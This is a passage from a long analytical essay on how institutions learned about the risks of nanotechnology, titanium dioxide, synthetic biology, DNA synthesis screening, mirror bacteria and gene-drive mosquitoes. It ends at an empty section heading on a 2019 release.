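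Some of what the jurors wanted did happen. EU law has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013, and food companies since December 2014. But the academies had recommended such labels a year before the jury met, and nothing suggests that the jury influenced the European rules.

The jury did little to inform the wider public. Jones found only one article about the verdict in the national newspapers, a short piece in The Guardian, the project's media partner. He suspected that a hostile verdict would have attracted far more coverage.

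### The Nanodialogues

Demos and Lancaster University ran four more exercises, the Nanodialogues, in 2005 and 2006 for £210,000. The best documented one concerned a real decision about injecting iron nanoparticles into polluted soil and groundwater to break down industrial chemicals. Engineers in other countries had begun doing this, and the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England and Wales, wanted to know what the public would think of it. Thirteen people from east London met on three days in early 2006, heard from eleven experts and agreed on twelve recommendations.

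*A people's inquiry on nanotechnology and the environment* (Irving, Bone and colleagues, 2006) includes officials' reply to each of the panel's recommendations. The main recommendation was that nanoparticles should not be used on contaminated land until scientists knew more about their long-term effects. The officials agreed and said they had asked industry to hold off. They rejected the proposal to make companies publish all their test results, because some would be commercially confidential.

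Much of this confirmed an existing policy. In 2004 the academies had already recommended prohibiting such use, and Irving and colleagues observed that the panel's conversation closely matched the one British scientists were having. That is good evidence that lay people can handle the subject, but it also means officials might have reached the same position without the panel. The Agency did plan one practical change, to brief its local staff and work with councils so that nobody approved a clean-up project without considering the nanoparticles.

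The other three exercises achieved less. In one, on how research councils should involve the public, only four members of the public attended the final session and wrote the recommendations. Participedia, an online archive of such exercises, lists a later joint response from the two councils involved. In another, on clean water, participants in Zimbabwe asked for local research and affordable technology. The third used focus groups to test Unilever's ideas for hair products, toothpaste and food.

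A later dialogue came closer to influencing a decision. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, had to choose which medical uses of nanotechnology to support. It held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, asking 22 members of the public in each city about six possible uses. The participants preferred early diagnosis and better-targeted drugs, and the council's expert advisers then recommended those two. Clinicians, companies and academics had also given advice, so the experts may have preferred them anyway, but Jones thinks the public's views had a significant effect. Unlike the jury, this dialogue had a date, a budget and an official waiting for the answer.

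### The United States and France

Congress encouraged citizens' panels when it set up the national nanotechnology programme in 2003. *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports on the largest American attempt, which the National Science Foundation funded through a university research centre. The forum put 86 people on six panels in different states. According to the organisers' brochure, quoted in Foresight Institute's *US citizens weigh in on nanotechnology for human enhancement*, participants read background material, met in person and took part in nine two-hour online sessions with experts.

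The participants discussed using nanotechnology to improve healthy people's bodies and minds, which was much further from being sold than sunscreen. NC State's *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns* reports that before the discussions, 82 per cent were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would outweigh the risks. That share fell to 66 per cent afterwards.

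The organisers held a briefing in March 2009 for members of Congress interested in nanotechnology, and participants in Colorado wrote to their representatives. No federal rule appears to have changed as a result. No agency had a decision pending on human enhancement because it was still too far off.

France's National Commission for Public Debate planned a much bigger exercise, with 17 public meetings between October 2009 and February 2010. The commission is an independent body that usually deals with projects such as motorways and power lines. Protesters shouted down speakers at several meetings, and the organisers had to abandon some and replace others with closed or online sessions.

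The protesters' main complaint was that the government had already made up its mind. It had announced a €70 million nanotechnology programme a few months before the debate began, and Grenoble, where opposition was strongest, already had a large research centre. Miah (2017) recounts in *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* that activists in Grenoble painted "No Nano" on the city's old fortress.

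The critics had a point about the timing, but it also applied to a decision many of them would have welcomed. The August 2009 law that ordered the debate also committed the state to making companies declare the nanoparticles they made, imported or sold. France had therefore chosen its most important new rule before the first meeting.

### The critics of upstream engagement

Some critics thought these exercises gave the public too little power. In *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement*, Jasber Singh, a researcher on the jury, compares its two halves. The jurors helped to choose the witnesses for the half on young people and crime, but the organisers chose them for the half on nanotechnology. Scientists and officials also showed little interest in the jurors' views on crime and drugs, which worried the jurors more than nanotechnology did. Singh concludes that involving the public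 earlier, or "upstream", is no help "if the stream is polluted", meaning if research does not serve people's needs in the first place.

Marris and Rose suspected that many dialogues served to anticipate and ward off controversy. In 2009 a group of European academics warned that governments' handling of nanotechnology limited public debate and might repeat the mistakes made over GM crops, according to *Public must be involved in nanotech policy debate* (2009).

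Others thought the exercises gave the public too much influence. Jones reports the objection that a science minister answers to Parliament, which represents everybody, and should not answer to a few people on a citizens' jury. That is a fair objection to letting a jury decide, but nobody in Britain had proposed that. NanoJury UK never received a reply, which suggests that the greater risk was that juries would be ignored.

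Another difficulty was that people find it hard to discuss a technology that has no definite use yet, and panel members kept returning to products they could buy. One scientist complained to Gavelin and colleagues that members of the public "got hung up on Marks and Spencer's socks", which reportedly contained nanoparticles, when most of the research was about things like computer chips. But people were already wearing the socks, so the public had a better sense of where exposure was happening than the scientist did.

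At another event, a woman asked whether she should put sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children, and the scientists could not tell her. One of them later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells react to nanoparticles. This is the clearest case in these exercises of a lay person's question changing what a scientist planned to do, and she could ask it because the product was already on sale.

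### What was in the shops

In the mid-2000s no government knew how many nanotechnology products were on sale. The best-known attempt to count them came from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, launched in 2005. Its staff searched the internet for consumer products whose makers claimed to use nanotechnology. Their inventory listed 212 products when it was published in March 2006 and more than 1,300 five years later.

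A 2015 revision, prepared with help from researchers at Virginia Tech, listed 1,814 products from 622 companies in 32 countries. Health and fitness products, including cosmetics, clothing and sports equipment, made up 42 per cent of them. Silver, which manufacturers add to kill bacteria, was the most common named material, in 435 products.

These figures are a better guide to advertising than to exposure. The makers of about half the products did not say which nanomaterial they contained, and for 71 per cent of products the researchers could not find enough information to support the claim that they contained any. A tennis racket and a face cream each counted once, although only the cream goes on the skin. Some of the growth came from the researchers searching harder. The method also missed products whose makers used nanoparticles without advertising them, including most of the food that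 contained them.

The word "nano" in a product's name could be misleading. In March 2006, about a hundred people in Germany developed coughs and breathing trouble after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and some went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The maker withdrew the spray within days, and German government scientists later found that it contained no nanoparticles.

People noticed the harm from Magic Nano quickly because it was sudden and because German doctors have been legally required since 1990 to report poisonings to a federal institute. Slow or scattered harm is much harder to notice, and most worries about nanoparticles concerned harm of that kind.

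### Asking companies, then requiring them to answer

A regulator has to know who makes a material and where it goes before it can trace a slow harm to that material. In September 2006 Britain's environment department began asking companies to supply this information voluntarily. The east London panel had split over whether reporting should be compulsory. Some members thought a voluntary register would encourage dialogue, while others thought a compulsory one would be more robust. Officials told them the voluntary approach would produce evidence faster.

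Britain's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials received 13 submissions in two years, two of them from universities. Companies had little to gain from taking part. Collecting the data took time, the information might help a competitor, and describing a material in detail might attract questions that companies could avoid by not reporting. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an official advisory body, recommended compulsory reporting in 2008, but Britain never set up a national register. The chemicals law it inherited from the EU does require companies to describe the nanoscale forms of the substances they register.

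The United States had a similar experience. The EPA ran a voluntary programme from January 2008 to the end of 2009, in which 31 companies described 132 materials. Only four companies agreed to take part in the more demanding half, which involved producing new data. Partway through, the EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90 per cent of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market.

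That estimate gives a rough idea of how much companies' silence lowers the detection probability, q. If a regulator relies entirely on such a file, and a harmful material is as likely to be in it as any other, q cannot exceed 0.1, even if the regulator investigates every entry perfectly. In the worked example above, with a 30 per cent probability of harm, release was worthwhile only if q multiplied by the response probability, r, was at least 0.47. The true q could be higher, because doctors and university scientists also find harms, or lower, because a company with a worrying material has more reason than most to keep quiet about it.

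France made reporting compulsory in 2013. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanoparticle substance in a year must declare its identity, quantity and uses. In the first year, companies filed more than 3,400 declarations, covering about half a million tonnes. Several companies in a supply chain may declare the same substance, so the total is not directly comparable with Britain's 13, but double counting cannot explain such a large difference. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden later set up their own registers.

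The EPA's compulsory rule took effect in August 2017 and is narrower. Companies must report once on each material, sharing what they already know about its production, uses and health effects, but they don't have to run new tests. Small companies are exempt. Food, medicines, cosmetics and pesticides are also exempt because other laws cover them, though food and cosmetics are two of the main ways nanoparticles reach the body.

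A duty to report raises q only partway. The French register records where a substance is but not whether it has made anyone ill. In 2020 France's food and environmental safety agency also found that many declarations were too incomplete or unreliable for it to assess the risks. A regulator has to check what companies submit and connect it with evidence about health, and both tasks cost money long after the law has passed.

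### Titanium dioxide

Food manufacturers have used titanium dioxide since the 1960s to whiten sweets, icing, chewing gum and sauces. It has no nutritional value. Up to half the particles in the food-grade powder, called E171 in Europe, may be smaller than 100 nanometres. The EU generally counts a material as nano only if at least half its particles are that small, so E171 might not need the special label for nanomaterials.

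Half a century of use revealed almost nothing about whether it was safe to eat. Most people ate it without knowing, as they did GM ingredients in American food. In this case, there was also no unexposed population to compare them with.

The reassessment began because EU law required the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to review every additive approved before 2009. In 2016 EFSA found no cause for alarm about E171 but asked for more data. The next year French government researchers reported that about 40 per cent of rats given E171 in their drinking water for 100 days had developed small growths in the colon that can precede cancer. In a later industry-funded study, rats given E171 in their food did not develop such growths.

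France suspended E171 in food from January 2020. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe. It could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily amount. The EU banned E171 in food in early 2022 and gave manufacturers until August to stop using it.

EFSA had found that nobody could show E171 was safe, but it had not found that the additive harms people. Other authorities looked at much the same evidence and disagreed with EFSA. Britain's advisers on genetic damage found little evidence that titanium dioxide causes such damage, and British law still allows the additive. An expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization decided in 2023 that no limit on intake was needed. The US Food and Drug Administration allows titanium dioxide to make up as much as 1 per cent of a food's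 weight, though campaign groups petitioned the agency in 2023 to withdraw that permission.

The scientific dispute is largely about which experiments to count. Many used pure nanoparticles that researchers had separated in liquid, whereas the particles in food are larger on average and tend to clump together. EFSA gave weight to these studies because some of the particles in E171 are that small. The British advisers were more doubtful that the results applied to food. The dispute reflects a deeper disagreement about the burden of proof. Because the additive only makes food whiter, even a small and uncertain risk may be too much, and that is a value judgment that more rat studies will not settle.

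The EU left titanium dioxide in medicines, where it colours tablets and protects some drugs from light. Replacing it would mean reformulating and retesting tens of thousands of products, which could cause shortages. The exception is defensible because losing access to a medicine is worse than having sweets that are less white. It also fits the Collingridge dilemma, since regulators removed the substance only where that was easy.

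This case is an incomplete example of learning. Scientists noticed a possible harm and governments changed a rule, but nobody has shown that anyone's health improved. The important evidence came from laboratory animals and a compulsory review, and both could have been done before white sweets went on sale.

### Why was there so little protest?

Outside France, nanotechnology never produced a dispute as large as the one over GM crops. One explanation is that governments had learned from that dispute. They commissioned advice early, paid for safety research and put some uses on hold. The best evidence for this comes from workplaces. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh found that long carbon nanotubes, which are thin, stiff fibres, caused the same early damage in mice as asbestos. By 2013 the American institute for workplace safety had recommended a very low limit on nanotubes in factory air. The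 limit was only advisory, but unlike most rules on asbestos, it came while the industry was still small.

Miah describes a less careful factory in China, where seven women fell ill and two of them died. Doctors found nanoparticles in the fluid around the women's lungs, but the room had hardly any ventilation, so other fumes may have been responsible.

The other explanation is that the public never noticed. In American polls between 2006 and 2009, about two thirds of people had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In 2018 French inspectors reported finding nanoparticles in 39 per cent of the foods they had tested, and almost none of those foods were labelled as containing them. The public's silence is therefore no better evidence of safety than American shoppers' silence about GM soya was.

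For consumer products, the second explanation fits the evidence better. Citizens' panels reached perhaps a few hundred people in Britain, officials often did not reply to them, and the voluntary registers were nearly empty. So few people knew about these arrangements that they probably could not have reassured the public. Nanotechnology may also have been hard to protest against, because it covers thousands of unrelated materials and had no single company for protesters to focus on, as opponents of GM crops had with Monsanto.

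The French experience with E171 supports this reading. In 2016 a campaign group, Agir pour l'Environnement, had several popular foods tested and published the names of those containing nanoparticles, including a well-known biscuit and a chewing gum. These results and the rat study the following year turned an obscure additive into a national issue, and some French confectioners dropped it before the law required them to. People in Britain ate similar sweets, but there was no such campaign, and E171 remained legal there.

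## Synthetic biology: deliberation before release

Synthetic biologists design new organisms or redesign existing ones for new purposes. They can order DNA from a company, put it into yeast or bacteria, and have the microbes make a drug, a fuel or a flavouring. The field's boundary with older genetic engineering is vague, which complicates federal oversight and makes spending hard to track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic/Engineering Biology*.

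Scientists and governments discussed the risks of synthetic biology before most of its products existed, so its history is a test of whether institutions can learn about a risk without first exposing the public to it.

### Asilomar

The model for this kind of foresight is a meeting of biologists in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They had recently learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in laboratory animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

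In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people came to Asilomar, most of them biologists, with a few lawyers and some journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to its estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few would stay off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued similar guidelines that its grant-holders had to follow. The guidelines also banned the deliberate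 release of modified organisms into the environment.

Researchers then tested whether some of the events they had feared could happen. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut, and tumour-virus DNA carried by bacteria was far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. This was learning rather than just habituation, because researchers had measured the risk before NIH relaxed the rules. But the tests covered only the hazards that scientists had thought of, and mostly one feeble strain of bacteria. Outdoor release came much later, in 1987, when a company sprayed modified bacteria on a Californian strawberry patch to protect the plants from frost.

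Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, which limited the meeting to questions that biologists could hope to settle in four days. At the time, the Soviet Union was expanding a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

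In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, unwilling to leave the matter to scientists, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents, who spent months questioning experts. The panel recommended allowing the work with some safeguards beyond those the NIH required, and the council made those extra safeguards law early in 1977.

### The British dialogue of 2010

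Two British research councils, one for the biological sciences and one for engineering, were already funding synthetic biology and wanted to know what the public thought of it. They hired the research company TNS-BMRB to run an upstream engagement exercise. TNS-BMRB's *Synthetic Biology Dialogue* describes how the company interviewed 41 scientists, regulators, campaigners and others, then used their answers to plan three workshops for the public.

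The company recruited 160 people in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and North Wales and paid them to take part. It sorted most of them into groups by age, sex and social class. Attendance fell from 152 at the first workshop to 137 at the second and 129 at the third. The first was an evening introduction. The second, a full day, covered experts' opinions, funding and regulation. The third covered specific uses, including a malaria drug, biofuels, pollution-eating microbes and crops.

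The participants gave synthetic biology conditional support. They found the science both exciting and frightening, and were more comfortable with microbes sealed in a factory than with microbes in a field or a human body. They wanted scientists to explain what the research was for, why they wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what else the research might do, and how they knew they were right.

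Participants also noticed that each scientist described their own work as routine, even though the field seemed likely to transform medicine and industry, so it was unclear who would think about the field as a whole. Specialists can easily miss this problem. Participants also worried about relying on voluntary regulation without specific standards.

A few years later, Starkbaum, Braun and Dabrock (2015), in *The synthetic biology puzzle*, reported similar attitudes among 69 people in nine discussion groups in Austria and Germany. These groups favoured introducing the technology gradually. They talked much more about the benefits of a malaria drug than about those of biofuel or a virus to control insects, and often asked whether a less risky solution would do. Neither exercise can show what share of a country agreed, but the two teams found similar attitudes using different methods.

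The British participants feared that officials would ignore them, and TNS-BMRB told the councils they had a duty to respond and report back. In 2013 the engineering council adopted a framework asking researchers to consider the purposes and possible effects of their work, which is close to what the participants had wanted. The framework came partly from the dialogue and partly from other controversies.

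### The public that officials imagined

Marris (2015) argues in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat* that officials misunderstood the dialogue because they had already decided what the public was like. Claire Marris, a social scientist, had spent five years working among synthetic biologists and sitting on their committees. She calls the officials' attitude "synbiophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology. In 2009, before the dialogue's results came out, the engineering council listed "public perceptions and fears" as the main threat to the field.

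Marris describes how this expectation shaped what officials heard. The organisers held votes at the start and end of a day on whether each use was useful, risky or morally acceptable, so the scientists present left thinking the point was to measure approval. The press release announced that most people supported the research, with conditions. Officials took the conditions to be about safety rules and moral side effects, but the participants' questions were largely about who chooses what to research, and why. The councils and universities then pressed scientists to advertise bigger benefits, although people had asked for openness.

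The same thing happened to Marris's own writing. In 2012 she and a colleague, Jane Calvert, worked on a chapter of the national plan for synthetic biology with the working title "Acceptability". They persuaded the group to change the title to "Responsible Research and Innovation", and the text argued that managing risks would not win acceptance unless the research brought clear public benefits. The final layout restored "Public acceptability" as a prominent subheading, and the summary reduced the chapter to awareness, training and obeying the rules. In a later article, Marris and Calvert concluded that ideas that challenge officials' basic assumptions rarely survive such a process.

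Marris is not a neutral witness, since her own text was at stake, but the documents she quotes support her. Her argument is weaker because some opposition was real. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* notes that 111 organisations called for a moratorium in 2012. The officials wrongly assumed that the wider public felt the same way. In a 2013 American poll that Marris cites, 61 per cent wanted synthetic biology to move forward with more study of its effects, and 34 per cent wanted a ban until scientists understood the risks better. Most respondents had heard little or nothing about synthetic biology beforehand.

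Officials who expected a repeat of the dispute over GM crops were also choosing a comparison, and Torgersen and Schmidt (2013) explain in *Frames and comparators* how such comparisons shape a debate. People cannot easily debate a technology that hardly exists, so they borrow the terms of an older debate, and those terms determine which questions seem relevant and which experts are heard. When people compare synthetic biology with GM crops, they argue about risk and expect conflict. When they compare it with nanotechnology, they talk about progress and leave the risks to specialists. When they compare it with computing, they treat the technology as a gadget and the public as its users, and they see deliberate misuse as the main danger.

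Torgersen and Schmidt conclude from this that controversy draws people into a public debate, but that organisers usually want to prevent it. An exercise that starts a broad debate has therefore failed to do what many of its sponsors hoped. Torgersen and Schmidt describe how debates might develop and do not claim to know which comparison would prevail.

Different groups compared synthetic biology to different technologies. British officials still had GM crops in mind, according to *From experiments of concern to groups of concern* (2020). Campaigners called the field "extreme genetic engineering", while many of its founders came from computing and talked of circuits and standard parts. Schwarz-Plaschg argues that a variety of analogies is useful because no single one covers everything that matters about a new technology.

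Most shoppers never joined the debate. The Wilson Center (2016) counted 68 synthetic biology products on or near the market in 2012 and 108 in 2014. *Anticipating governance challenges in synthetic biology* reports that developers of menthol made by engineered microbes hoped to sell it as "natural", partly because they feared that customers would reject anything genetically modified. If they succeed, their customers will be no better able to learn from the product than Americans who eat unlabelled GM soya.

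### "Prudent vigilance" in the United States

In May 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States announced that it had put a complete genome, assembled from chemicals, into a bacterium of another species, and that the cell had reproduced. President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to review the whole field of synthetic biology. That December its report, *New Directions* (2010), recommended "prudent vigilance", under which the government would assess the risks before and after projects begin, keep assessing them as the technology spreads, and be able to limit its use if necessary.

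The commission chose to rely on existing bodies and the NIH guidelines that came out of Asilomar, rather than a moratorium or a new agency. It made 18 recommendations and wanted first results on seven of them within 18 months. One was to look for gaps in how agencies assessed synthetic organisms before release outdoors. Another was to review the risks from all kinds of laboratories, including amateur ones. The commission thought the government should consider compulsory oversight of every researcher, whoever funded the work, if that review found serious unmanaged dangers.

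Fifty-eight environmental, public interest and religious groups rejected the recommendations, according to ETC Group's *Groups Criticize Presidential Commission's Recommendations on Synthetic Biology*. *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology* (Hoffman, 2010) called prudent vigilance a poor substitute for precaution. Prudent vigilance is a reasonable policy for a young field if someone is actually monitoring the risks.

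In early 2012, a few months before the first deadlines, the Wilson Center published a scorecard on the commission's 18 recommendations. The government had fulfilled none of them and had done nothing about seven, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card*. In February 2016, more than five years after the commission reported, the Wilson Center wrote that most of the recommendations were still unfulfilled. The commission's plan depended on a high detection probability, but the research that could raise it, on risks and on ethical, legal and social questions, received 1 per cent or less of federal spending on synthetic biology.

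The Netherlands had a similar experience. In 2006 the Rathenau Instituut, the country's office for technology assessment, published one of the first studies of synthetic biology's social effects and sent parliament a summary. Rerimassie (2016) recounts in *Exploring Political Views on Synthetic Biology in the Netherlands* that Labour members asked the government some questions and ministers asked an advisory committee to monitor the field. Parliament held no debate on the subject for the next five years. By 2011 the institute doubted that busy members of parliament would take an interest, so it organised a debate between the youth wings of seven political parties and students who were building synthetic organisms.

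Between 2004 and 2011, organisations around the world published at least 39 English-language reports on synthetic biology, many of which covered the same worries. Another report would have added little. As with NanoJury UK, the deliberation lacked an official who had to make a decision.

### Screening DNA orders

One worry on the list did lead to a practical measure. In 2002 scientists in New York State announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from mail-order DNA. Companies that make DNA can reduce the danger by comparing each order with known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins and checking who the customer is. In 2009 several large companies agreed on a common way to do this. In October 2010 the US government issued guidance that recommended both checks, but no company had to follow it.

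Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. Williams and Kane (2023), in *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, cite warnings that misuse could cause a pandemic far worse than COVID-19. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) replies to warnings of this kind that an attacker who obtained the material would still need practical skills learned in the laboratory and a way to turn a pathogen into a weapon. These obstacles reduce the estimated danger but are a weak argument against screening, because the checks cost little compared with the expected harm from even a small chance of catastrophe.

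Voluntary screening had the same weakness as Britain's voluntary register of nanomaterials. A company that screened had to pay for staff and delay some orders, while a competitor that didn't could sell faster and at lower prices. This helps explain why many companies came to want a legal requirement. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support as one reason for the growing political momentum in the United States, along with several biosecurity incidents and bipartisan agreement on national security.

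The first attempt at a binding rule stalled. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from gene synthesis companies that screen orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) came out that July, but the replacement did not come out until 5 November 2026.

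Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, and the last will apply from October 2027, 17 years after the voluntary guidance. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

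The biosecurity experts who welcomed the policy also pointed out what it leaves uncovered:

- It applies only to researchers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- It exempts DNA shorter than 50 base pairs, or letters of genetic code, which Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers a loophole.
- It covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy those back.
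- It gives the enforcement work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) without assured funding.

The first gap is the most serious, because a person planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says Congress could close the gap with an existing text. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simpler to screen everybody. Hopkins expects something similar abroad, where companies that want American customers may adopt American standards.

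In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Up to a fifth of companies could then still be selling without full checks, so Monrad and colleagues also want to keep would-be attackers from finding out which suppliers those are.

### A gap closed before publication

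Screening has to keep up with advances in the science it covers. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and other organisations reported that AI tools for designing proteins had created a gap in what screening software could detect. They worked entirely on computers and made no dangerous proteins.

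The researchers told the software's developers privately. The developers patched their products, and the team published only after testing them again. Detection improved greatly, though the patched software still missed some cases. The team also withheld the most sensitive data, which other scientists can obtain only by applying to a non-profit organisation that checks who they are and why they want it.

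This is the closest synthetic biology has come to complete societal learning before any known harm. Somebody looked for a weakness, found its cause, got it corrected and measured the improvement. A response was likely because a few developers supplied much of the industry and a patch takes little work. The improvement has no effect at companies that do not screen, and only a rule can get them to start.

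The team borrowed its procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw customarily give the manufacturer time to fix it before announcing it. Torgersen and Schmidt had expected the comparison with computing to make people think less about risks other than deliberate misuse. In this case the problem was deliberate misuse, and computer security already had a tested way of handling it.

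### Mirror organisms

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with left-handed building blocks in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each.

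Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria. The scientists concluded that a mirror bacterium might escape most of these defences and spread through people, animals and plants. They thought making one was at least ten years away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders not pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

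The signatories included people who had wanted to build mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project. The warning is more credible than one from outsiders because these signatories had something to lose by it. But it is based on reasoning and on experiments with mirror molecules, and nobody can run the decisive test without creating the danger it describes.

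The discussion continued in 2025 at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar, at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at the University of Manchester. Philanthropists paid for a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to keep it going. The participants largely agreed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but found it harder to agree on which earlier steps to restrict, because some of the same components would help make mirror drugs. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium, and the British government's science office published an assessment.

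Binding rules have come more slowly. In its January 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that there was still no international plan for dealing with mirror life. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) covers safety and security in the wider field of building cells from parts, which is the most likely route to a mirror cell.

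The scientists behind the 1974 pause, the software patch and the mirror-life warning could act on the danger themselves, by stopping an experiment, calling a developer or dropping a project. The presidential commission and the Rathenau Instituut had to persuade people with more urgent business to act. But scientists can restrain only colleagues willing to listen. The 1974 pause did not bind the Soviet weapons programme, and a voluntary agreement on mirror life would not bind a determined government or company.

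For now the agreement requires little sacrifice, since nobody's harvest, medicine or income depends on mirror bacteria. That could change, because mirror molecules are slow and expensive for chemists to make, and one of the original reasons for wanting a mirror bacterium was that it might produce them cheaply.

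## Genetically modified mosquitoes: release in stages

Biologists have agreed not to make mirror bacteria, partly because nobody could recall them after an escape. Other biologists hope to release a mosquito that nobody could recall either, with a genetic change that spreads by itself and might rid large parts of Africa of malaria. They planned to work up to that release in stages, beginning with mosquitoes that leave no descendants.

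The possible benefit is far larger than that of GM maize in Britain. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, and 95 per cent of the burden fell on Africa, according to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*. Bed nets, spraying, drugs and vaccines have prevented millions of deaths, but some mosquitoes now survive the insecticides and some parasites are becoming less sensitive to the drugs.

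### Changes that die out and changes that spread

A mosquito with one copy of a modified gene normally passes it to half its offspring. Whether anyone can undo a release depends on what the gene does to the offspring that inherit it, and on whether it is inherited at this normal rate.

The simplest modification makes males sterile. They mate, the eggs fail to hatch, and the modification disappears when the males die. Oxitec, a British company, uses a self-limiting gene instead. Daughters that inherit it die before adulthood, while sons survive and pass it to half their young. Once releases stop, the number of carriers roughly halves each generation because the daughters die, so about a thousandth remain after ten generations.

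A gene drive breaks the normal rule that a parent with one copy of a gene passes it to about half its offspring. In the usual design, the drive gene produces an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive gene into the gap. The parent then passes the gene to 99 per cent or more of its offspring, according to T-invariant's *No Mosquito in the Ointment* (2025). Suppose the drive version makes up one in 1,000 copies of a gene in the wild population. An ordinary gene that did no harm would stay at about that level, but a drive inherited 99 per cent of the time would nearly double each generation while it was rare and make up more than half of all copies by the tenth. Any harm to the carriers would slow its spread.

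One such drive disrupts a gene needed for female development. Females with two altered copies neither bite nor lay eggs, but those with one copy can still breed and pass on the altered gene. The drive can therefore spread from a few mosquitoes until it is common enough to make the population collapse. In laboratory cages and large indoor enclosures, small releases of gene-drive mosquitoes have caused captive populations to collapse.

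A developer can end a release of sterile or self-limiting mosquitoes by releasing no more of them. Nobody can recall the genes in a gene drive, and they may inevitably cross borders, as The Independent, a Ugandan magazine, points out. Some researchers are considering drives that fade out, for use against invasive animals in New Zealand. In Gans's model of irreversible release, the planner chooses how much of society to commit, but with a self-sustaining drive, a small release can become a very large one without anyone deciding to expand it.

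### The plan for Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a non-profit research consortium led from Imperial College London, began work in Burkina Faso in 2012. Its main funders are the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Diabate (2020), in *Strategies for stakeholder and public engagement*, set out the three phases his team planned there:

- Sterile males, a "learning phase" that would not affect the number of malaria mosquitoes.
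- "Male bias" mosquitoes, which have mostly sons (about 95 per cent in the laboratory). The modification lasts only a few generations.
- Gene-drive mosquitoes, which might suppress malaria mosquitoes for good.

The team imported the sterile strain in 2016 and spent three years preparing to release it. Diabate lists the steps for gaining local agreement: find out who has an interest, give them information, consult and negotiate with them, deal with grievances, involve them in monitoring, and report back. Bana, a village of about 760 people, accepted the release, and the national biosafety agency and an ethics committee approved it.

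Moloo (2018) objected that the agreement of a few residents was not enough. Target Malaria had said that getting consent from every person affected was not practical, and Moloo replied that consent mattered precisely because so many people were affected. This objection is strong for a gene drive, which could affect people in several countries, but weak for sterile males, which die within days close to where they are released. A drive would need agreement between governments, and researchers do not learn how to get that by asking villages for consent.

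### What the 2019 release measured

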